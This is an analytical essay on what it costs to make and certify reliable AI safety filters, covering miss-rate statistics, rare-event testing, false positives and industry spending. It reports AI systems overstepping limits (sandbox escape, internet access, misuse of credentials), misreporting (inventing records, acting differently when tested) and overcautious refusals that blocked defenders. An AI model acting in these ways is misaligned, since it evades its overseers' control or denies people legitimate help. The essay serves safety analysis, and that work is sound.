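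The limit theorem assumes that the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the ideal ones shrinks to zero as training compute grows, but not how quickly, so it can't be used to work out how much compute a given level of safety takes. Suppose the gap is 1/C, where C is the training compute in some unit. Cutting the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes ten times as much compute. If the gap is instead 1/log₁₀(C), it still shrinks to zero, but the same improvement requires increasing C from 10^10 to 10^100, which is more compute than anyone could ever use.

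## What does it cost to show that a filter is reliable enough?

A filter can be extremely reliable without anyone knowing it. Suppose one filter misses 1 harmful case in 10,000 and another misses 1 in a million. If a developer tests each on 1,000 harmful cases, both will probably catch them all, with a chance of about 90% for the first filter and 99.9% for the second. The better filter may need little extra compute to run, but showing that it is better takes far more testing.

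### The rule of three

If a filter misses a share ε of harmful cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − ε)^n. When a filter has passed all n tests, statisticians usually reject any value of ε that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) ≈ −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly −ε, so

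ε ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who haven't yet had a disastrous complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1%.

The table applies the rule to filters. Its last column assumes that one message in 100,000 is harmful.

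| Miss rate to establish | Harmful test cases, with no misses | Ordinary messages that contain this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 300 trillion |

A service that handles two billion messages a day would take five months to receive 300 billion. Its staff would also have to find the 3 million harmful messages among them, including any the filter missed, and would need a check more reliable than the filter to do so.

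To have a good chance of passing such a test, a filter must be more reliable than the target the developer wants to certify. A filter that misses exactly one case in a million has only a 5% chance of passing 3 million tests without a miss. For a 90% chance, its miss rate has to be about 1 in 28 million. On the hypothetical logarithmic curve from earlier, this extra reliability adds about 0.7 percentage points to the overhead. On the power curve with k = 1, it multiplies the overhead by 28.

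The developer can instead allow some misses and run more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million tests, of which about 100 would be failures. The rule of three requires only 300,000 tests at that rate, but it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

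### A cost that comes once per version

The number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε, so each extra nine of reliability requires ten times as many tests. This is true even if the compute needed to run the filter grows only as log(1/ε). But the developer runs these tests only once per version, and can spread the compute they use over all the traffic that version handles.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with a 200-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter filter, runs tests of 2,000 tokens each, about a tenth of the average Claude.ai exchange. Three million tests would use about as much compute as 300,000 ordinary exchanges. If the version serves 100 million exchanges before the developer replaces it, testing adds 0.3% to the compute. For a target of one in a billion, testing would add about 300%, while running the filter would add 4.5% on the logarithmic curve. A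 service with 100 billion exchanges per version could test to one in a billion and add only 0.3%. Big companies therefore have an advantage in proving high reliability, much as they do with batching.

At a target of one in a million, harmful cases are harder to obtain than compute. A person who wrote one every five minutes would need 250,000 hours to write 3 million. Language models can write them much faster, but 3 million variations on 1,000 basic requests are not 3 million independent tests. If the filter's errors on two variations of the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of judges gives a rough estimate of 10,000 independent cases. The upper bound is then about 1 in 3,300, and more variations of the same requests would hardly lower it.

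Labeling mistakes also matter more at low miss rates. If 1 in 1,000 of the cases labeled harmful is actually harmless, a perfect filter will let through about 3,000 of the 3 million, and each will look like a miss. Labeling harmful answers as harmless is more dangerous because it hides real misses. A test that relies on a weak judge of harmful answers can record zero misses because the judge failed to detect the same answers the filter let through. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns of a similar problem and advises readers who see a treatment reported as having no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

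### Testing where failures are likely

Developers who know roughly where a filter fails can use importance sampling, which needs fewer tests. Suppose nearly all of a filter's misses involve one cipher, which appears in 1 harmful case in 1,000, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of those. Its overall miss rate is then about one in a million, and a developer who samples harmful cases at random needs about 100 million of them to see 100 misses. If half the test cases use the cipher, about 200,000 are enough. Because the cipher is then 500 times as common in the test as among harmful cases overall, each miss that involves it counts as 1/500 of a miss in the final estimate.

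Kim and colleagues automated the search for such weak spots, using school maths problems. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by filling in different names and numbers. Three fairly small models answered them: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model's answer was a majority vote over several attempts.

The errors clustered on particular problems. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

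The search started with every value equally likely in each slot. After each of ten rounds, it raised the probability of the values that appeared in failed problems. Kim and colleagues then mixed the resulting distribution with the original, so every problem kept some chance of selection, and weighted the failures to undo the sampling bias.

On one template, with 16 votes per answer, this method measured Gemini's failure rate as precisely as random sampling with 156 times fewer tests. That was by far the largest saving. With eight votes on the same template it was about threefold. Most of the other savings were more than twofold, and on one of Gemini's templates there was almost none. Voting helps because it removes occasional slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, which are easier to locate. (To afford the experiment, Kim and colleagues drew repeatedly from a store of saved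 answers instead of generating new ones for every test.)

Measurements this precise can distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.0614% and gpt-oss-20b's was 0.0254%.

The method can't locate failures until some have been observed. Some models made no errors on a template in a million tests, so Kim and colleagues used plain counting for these, which gave an upper bound of 5.3 errors in a million. (The rule of three would give 3 in a million, but they used a stricter 99% interval.) That bound is low enough to establish five nines (99.999% reliability) on those templates.

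Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the savings depend on failures being concentrated in a small part of the input space, and they leave safety guardrails to future work. A maths template has a known list of slots and values. A developer could similarly describe attacks by topic, language, length and disguise, but the search would never test a disguise missing from the list.

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model directly.

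Their experiments also show why a few samples per prompt are misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With random sampling, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries per request. Rewording a request, even with no intent to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

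Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this took over 800 times less compute on average than direct sampling, including training. The events were appearances of particular tokens in the output, chosen because their true probabilities could be checked. In tests on GPT-2 with 128 samples per estimate, the error was still around a factor of 16 at the 95th percentile. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid retraining by repeatedly shifting sampling towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the event.

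A developer could use these methods to estimate how often a model writes a harmful answer that its filter then passes. The estimate would apply only to the prompts tested.

### When the inputs change

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the filter will handle in use. Suppose a filter catches all 3 million test cases, and a month later attackers invent a disguise that the filter misses 10% of the time. If they use the disguise in only 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, the overall miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the bound from the test. The miss rate will rise as more attackers learn to use the disguise.

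OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* states that exhaustive testing is impossible because nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter. The company relies on fixed tests for known problems, such as agents that bypass an explicit refusal of permission, and on observations of real work. Both methods can miss failures. Real work may never produce the rarest ones, and OpenAI's own researchers may use a model differently from its customers.

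A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This affects tests of a monitor, because an agent that behaves differently during a test doesn't show the monitor the behaviour it would need to catch in production. As models improve, they get better at spotting fake data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so a new generation may recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous one. A simple text classifier doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same text the same score in a test and in production.

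OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. A test can therefore help a developer choose between two models and still give the wrong failure rate for both.

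When the filter or the model it guards changes, old test results may be weaker evidence of the filter's reliability. The developer can easily rerun the old test cases, but if the new filter was trained on the cases the old one missed, a perfect score may only mean that it has learned those cases. Measuring its miss rate then requires new ones.

Starting from scratch would also waste information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that statisticians should combine a count of zero with what they already know, and warn that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an old filter misses 1 case in 600, and an improved version catches all 1,000 of its test cases. The rule of three gives the new filter an upper bound of about 1 in 333. A developer who treated this bound as the actual miss rate would keep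 the old filter, although the new one is probably better.

If experience with earlier versions is worth a million tests without a miss, a target of one miss in a million requires only 2 million more on the new version. That experience might be worth a million tests or a hundred, depending on how much the filter, the model and the attackers have changed, and the statistics can't determine which.

### Evidence beyond counting

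Red-teaming can put an upper bound on how often a particular group of attackers succeeds. Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 3,000 hours on its first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. If finding one were equally likely in every hour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. That rate might discourage an amateur, but a team of 25 could work 1,000 hours in a week. The bound also applies only to attackers with similar skills and tools, since a better method can suddenly raise the rate.

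Trial runs on live traffic, in which a filter scores exchanges without blocking anything, measure false positives much more precisely than misses. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce about 500 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9%. But if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same million contain only about ten harmful ones. A filter that caught all ten could still miss up to 26% of harmful exchanges in general.

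Live traffic can also make comparisons between models more realistic. OpenAI gives different models the same past conversations, with identifying details removed, and lets each continue from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' replies. The agent may be able to tell from these replies that its environment is artificial, so the problem of models recognizing tests returns.

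OpenAI uses its auditing agents to look for failures too rare for either approach. The agents change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, and the developer can then test whether the monitors would detect it. But finding a failure doesn't establish how often it happens, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

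Developers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but its guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

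A safety case can reach a low overall bound with far fewer tests by dividing the claim into parts. Suppose a developer shows that a filter misses at most 1 attack in 1,000 and that a separate monitor also misses at most 1 in 1,000. Each claim takes 3,000 tests. If the two fail independently, at most one attack in a million gets past both, and the developer has needed 6,000 tests instead of 3 million. (The confidence is slightly lower, because both bounds have to hold.)

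But the monitor only matters for attacks that get past the filter, and those may be unusually hard to detect. If most of them use a cipher that the monitor can't decode either, it might miss half of them, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000. To rule this out by counting, the developer would have to test the monitor on 3,000 attacks that got past the filter. If the filter misses 1 in 1,000 attacks, collecting those 3,000 would take 3 million attempts.

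## What else does a stricter target cost, and how much is worth paying?

Lowering a filter's threshold takes no extra compute, but it makes the filter block more harmless exchanges. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, nearly all of them harmless. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the extra share that Anthropic's first classifiers refused, the filter would block about 380,000 harmless exchanges a day. At 0.05%, the share that Anthropic's later production system refused, it would block about 50,000.

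### What a lower threshold costs harmless users

The table shows what happens on the same service if the developer lowers the filter's threshold and changes nothing else. The filter initially misses 1% of harmful cases and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, and its scores follow two bell curves, one for harmful cases and one for harmless ones.

| Miss rate | False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked per day |
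|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 4.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.5% | 12.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 25% | 25 million |

The filter blocks another 900,000 harmless exchanges a day when the target tightens from 1 miss in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and almost 13 million more a day when it tightens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000.

Putting a price on wrong blocks lets us compare them with compute. Suppose each one costs the user 10 cents in lost time, and each exchange costs the developer one cent to serve, or $1 million a day in total. Wrong blocks then cost users $38,000 a day at a rate of 0.38%, and $5,000 at 0.05%. If a larger filter could achieve the lower rate without missing more, it would be worth paying up to $33,000 a day extra for it, a 3.3% overhead.

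Some wrong blocks cost far more than 10 cents. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the writer's team asked coding agents running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own open-source project, and both refused. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed models wouldn't help with the defence either, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. A filter that blocks defenders can add to the harm it is supposed to prevent, and its miss rate won't include that harm.

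### The wide margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the probably harmless requests that the company's filters block a "safety margin", and says the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals do such high-risk work every day. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, fall in between. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction so that fewer high-risk requests get through. It hasn't published a false-positive rate for Fable 5, so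 nobody outside the company can tell how many harmless users this extra blocking affects.

A blocked request goes to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, which makes each false positive less harmful. A user with a routine question may hardly notice the switch, but one who needs Fable's full ability loses most of the benefit of using it.

Despite the margin, the US government imposed export controls three days after the launch on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

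Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit. If so, the new filter prevents little harm from that technique while interrupting programmers more often. Anthropic did get its product back on the market, which was worth a great deal to the company.

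The margin was even wider in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, because dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The broad block let people use the model for other subjects while the team worked on a more precise filter.

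Over several weeks, the team rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. A better filter can therefore restore much of the service that harmless users lose to a low threshold, but it takes staff time to build. Anthropic says only that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't give miss rates for both versions, so part of the 85% could have come from letting more harmful requests through. In August the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

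### Waiting for the safeguards

Anthropic estimated that the alternative to blocking nearly all biology was to delay Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Delaying a release is another way to meet a stricter target, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, the company paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted until 1 October. In November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it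 was holding back and said its safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

The September pause did uncover security flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed them before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

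OpenAI hasn't put a price on these delays. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day more than the one it replaces. An 11-day delay to its release then costs $55 million, and if the delay also pushes back later models, the company loses more with each of them. A 20% monitoring overhead on $200 million of inference a year costs $40 million. With these invented figures, one short delay costs more than a year of monitoring. (A pause in training may delay a release by less than its own length, if other work can continue.)

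A pause doesn't necessarily leave the chips idle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the GPU allocation to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much compute as the Astra-class models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

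Unused compute was therefore a small part of the loss, at least in that week. The larger part was slower work on the most capable model, which is harder to measure. The slowdown also affected safety and security work, since most of the Astra-class compute between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing improvements in those areas.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* presents the chart as evidence that a restriction achieves little, even in a company that wants it to work. Whether that is fair depends on the restriction's purpose. If Astra was the danger, moving compute to weaker models did what OpenAI intended. But the chart suggests that the restriction hardly slowed AI research as a whole, if that was the purpose.

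### The best miss rate

A developer can compare the cost of a stricter target with the harm it prevents. Let L be the expected yearly loss if every harmful request got through. At a miss rate of ε, the expected yearly loss is L × ε.

On the logarithmic curve, the filter costs a × ln(1/ε) a year, where a is a constant. The developer wants the lowest total of

a × ln(1/ε) + L × ε

Lowering ε slightly costs a/ε for each unit of reduction and saves L. As long as a/ε is below L, the reduction is worth making. The best miss rate is where the two are equal:

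ε = a/L

On a power curve the filter costs a × ε^(−k), and the same reasoning gives

ε = (a × k/L)^(1/(k + 1))

Suppose a service spends $10 million a year on running its model, and apply the three hypothetical cost curves from earlier. On the logarithmic curve, each nine costs $50,000 a year, so a is $50,000 ÷ ln(10), or about $21,700. If the service receives 1,000 harmful requests a year and each would do $1 million of damage if answered, L is $1 billion. The best miss rate is a ÷ L, or about 1 in 46,000.

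| Curve | Best miss rate | Filter cost per year | Expected loss that remains | Filter cost if L is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 in 46,000 | $233,000 | $22,000 | $383,000 |
| Power, k = 1/2 | 1 in 3,400 | $585,000 | $292,000 | $5.8 million |
| Power, k = 1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $32 million |

On the logarithmic curve, the developer should stop at a miss rate of 1 in 46,000, because reducing it another tenfold would cost $50,000 and prevent less than $20,000 of expected loss. On the k = 1 curve, the best miss rate is 46 times as high, and the filter still costs more than four times as much.

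In the last column, the stakes are a thousand times higher. On the logarithmic curve, this adds three nines to the target and $150,000 to the cost. With k = 1, the cost rises by a factor of about 32, to more than three times the cost of running the model itself.

Spending stays finite in every case, although all three curves go to infinity as ε approaches zero. This is true whatever the shape of the curve, because a developer who ran no filter would lose L, so no sensible filter budget can exceed L. Aiming for zero misses regardless of cost would be the best choice only if L were infinite.

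Estimating L is the hard part, and how much a mistake matters depends on the curve. Suppose the developer in the example underestimates L by a factor of ten. On the logarithmic curve, the filter costs $50,000 less but the expected loss rises by $195,000, a net cost of about $145,000 a year. Overestimating L by a factor of ten costs only about $30,000, so when in doubt, this developer should err towards more nines. With k = 1, either mistake costs about $1.5 million, so this reason for caution disappears.

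Persistent attackers also raise the effective stakes. If an attacker who wants to cause a single disaster gets n tries, the chance of success is roughly n × ε, as long as that chance is small. The best miss rate on the logarithmic curve then falls to a/(n × L).

The damage from a miss also depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere. One of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. By this reasoning, L for an unchanged model falls as other tools catch up, so the best miss rate rises.

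### When the remaining choice is whether to deploy

If the error floor is 1 in 10,000 and L is $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million a year remains however much the developer spends on filtering. The developer then has to decide whether to offer the service at all.

Suppose the service is worth $20 million a year to the developer and its customers, after all costs except filtering and harm. Offering it would do more harm than good. If L were $1 billion, the loss at the floor would be $100,000 and the service would be well worth running. The service would break even if L were just under $200 billion.

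The value of the system therefore caps what safety can cost, even if the cost curve rises without limit. The k = 1 curve has no floor, but with L at $1 trillion, the best available combination of filter costs and remaining harm comes to about $63 million a year, so the developer does better to switch the service off and give up $20 million. For a very valuable system, the cap may still be enormous.

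Developers also have options between full release and none. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, and offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both choices reduce L, because fewer requests or fewer people can cause serious harm, and they give up only part of the system's value.

### Spending most where the stakes are highest

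Averages for a whole service don't show the large differences between requests. Ozzie Gooen points out in *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that multiplying the cost of the riskiest 0.1% of actions by 100 adds only about 10% to the total.

Gooen suggests two ways to separate out the critical work. Developers can learn to recognise it, and some cases are obvious, since migrating a large company's database matters more than migrating one on a laptop. They can also arrange the work so that only a few steps are dangerous. Companies already do this with bank accounts by giving access to a few trusted employees and making everyone else send them requests. For the most sensitive steps, Gooen imagines specially vetted agents, perhaps approved by a government, that cost 100 times as much to run as ordinary ones.

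The formulas for the best miss rate support using more compute to check actions that could do more damage, but how much more depends on the curve. On the logarithmic curve, an action that could do 10,000 times as much damage as another should get four more nines. That adds only two percentage points to the overhead on that action, so using 100 times the compute would be a waste. On the k = 1 curve, compute should grow with the square root of the potential damage, so the same action does justify 100 times the compute. Concentrating compute on the most dangerous actions therefore matters most where checking takes a lot of compute.

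Gooen concedes that risk could be spread too widely across tasks for anyone to concentrate the spending, though he doesn't expect this. Suppose the most dangerous 0.1% of actions carry 90% of the risk, the top 1% carry 99%, and the top 10% carry 99.9%. Even if the expensive checks are perfect, cutting the risk tenfold adds about 10% to total cost, a hundredfold about 100%, and a thousandfold about 1,000%. These increases follow the k = 1 curve again, entirely because of how the risk is distributed.

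One commenter on the post asked whether "top n%" ranks tasks by risk or models by capability. The commenter also pointed out that companies already run classifiers on every prompt and apply fewer controls to weaker models. Gooen replied that the ranking is by how much depends on the task, with a production database for a nuclear weapons programme near the top. He said existing classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous questions, such as how to build a bomb.

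His answer works better for accidents than for misuse. A company usually knows which of its databases matters and has no reason to hide that from the agent, while an attacker will try to make a dangerous task look ordinary. Anthropic's cyber categories have the same problem. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from crime in who is doing it and under what authority, which the text of a request often doesn't reveal. The company intends to keep blocking high-risk cyber work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

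### What society should spend

The best amount to spend is much larger if the loss includes everyone's lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of calculation to the risk that AI causes human extinction. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000).

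Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and α measures how effective the spending is. The removable part follows a logarithmic cost curve, and the rest is a floor.

In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Most of what remains is risk that spending can't remove, but the policy also leaves about a third of the removable risk, even with human extinction at stake.

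The best amount to spend depends heavily on how much of the risk spending can remove. In the baseline case, where it could remove half, the first dollar prevents roughly three dollars of expected loss. If it could remove only a tenth, the first dollar would prevent about 60 cents of expected loss, and the best amount to spend would be zero. When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

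Jones chose the ranges for these simulations himself, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of spending removes. The 65.1% is therefore the share of his assumptions that favour large spending, not the probability that large spending is right. His estimate also covers every way of reducing the risk, including research, so it doesn't show how much should go to filters. The rough scale still holds despite these doubts. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), and Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

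The baseline calculation leaves out future generations. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises the best amount from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting all the people who might ever live could make the loss so large that almost any sacrifice today would seem justified, much as an infinite L would. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on reasoning that would require such extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

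### Why companies spend less than that

A company bears only part of the loss when its filter fails. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would pay for 1% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own L is $10 million instead of $1 billion. On the logarithmic curve, the best miss rate for the company is about 1 in 460, compared with 1 in 46,000 for society. Choosing the looser target saves the company $100,000 a year on its filter but raises the total expected loss by more than $2 million.

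With k = 1, the company would spend $100,000 instead of $1 million, and the total expected loss would rise from $1 million to $10 million. This can happen when each company chooses the filter that is best for itself, even if none of them acts in bad faith.

Competition adds to the problem. Gilson reports that Jones describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company keeps racing because slowing down would still leave it exposed to the risk its rivals create, and because it may believe it is more careful than they are. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

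*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of Jensen and colleagues' model of a race between AI developers, finds that safety tends to be highest when one company has an overwhelming lead and can be careful without falling behind. Safety is lower when rivals are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one is slightly ahead, because those behind may sacrifice safety to catch up. A modest subsidy to a careful company can backfire for the same reason, if its rivals take more risks in response. Payments that depend on conduct, such as a discount on compute for companies that pass a safety audit, look more promising in this model than simply changing the price of compute.

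False positives can also drive users to competitors. The Batch's team could look for another model when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to do its security review, and Hugging Face did switch to an open-weight model. A developer that lowers its threshold may therefore lose harmless customers to a less careful rival, along with some of the attackers it was trying to stop.

Companies sometimes accept large costs anyway. OpenAI paused its own training twice in 2026, and the Fable 5 suspension cost Anthropic 19 days of sales over a jailbreak it considered minor. The threat of such a suspension raises a company's own L, perhaps above the harm the jailbreak could have done in this case. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share the same safety standards. He wants governments, auditors or international bodies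 to enforce those standards, so that a careful company no longer has to fear a rival that skips them.
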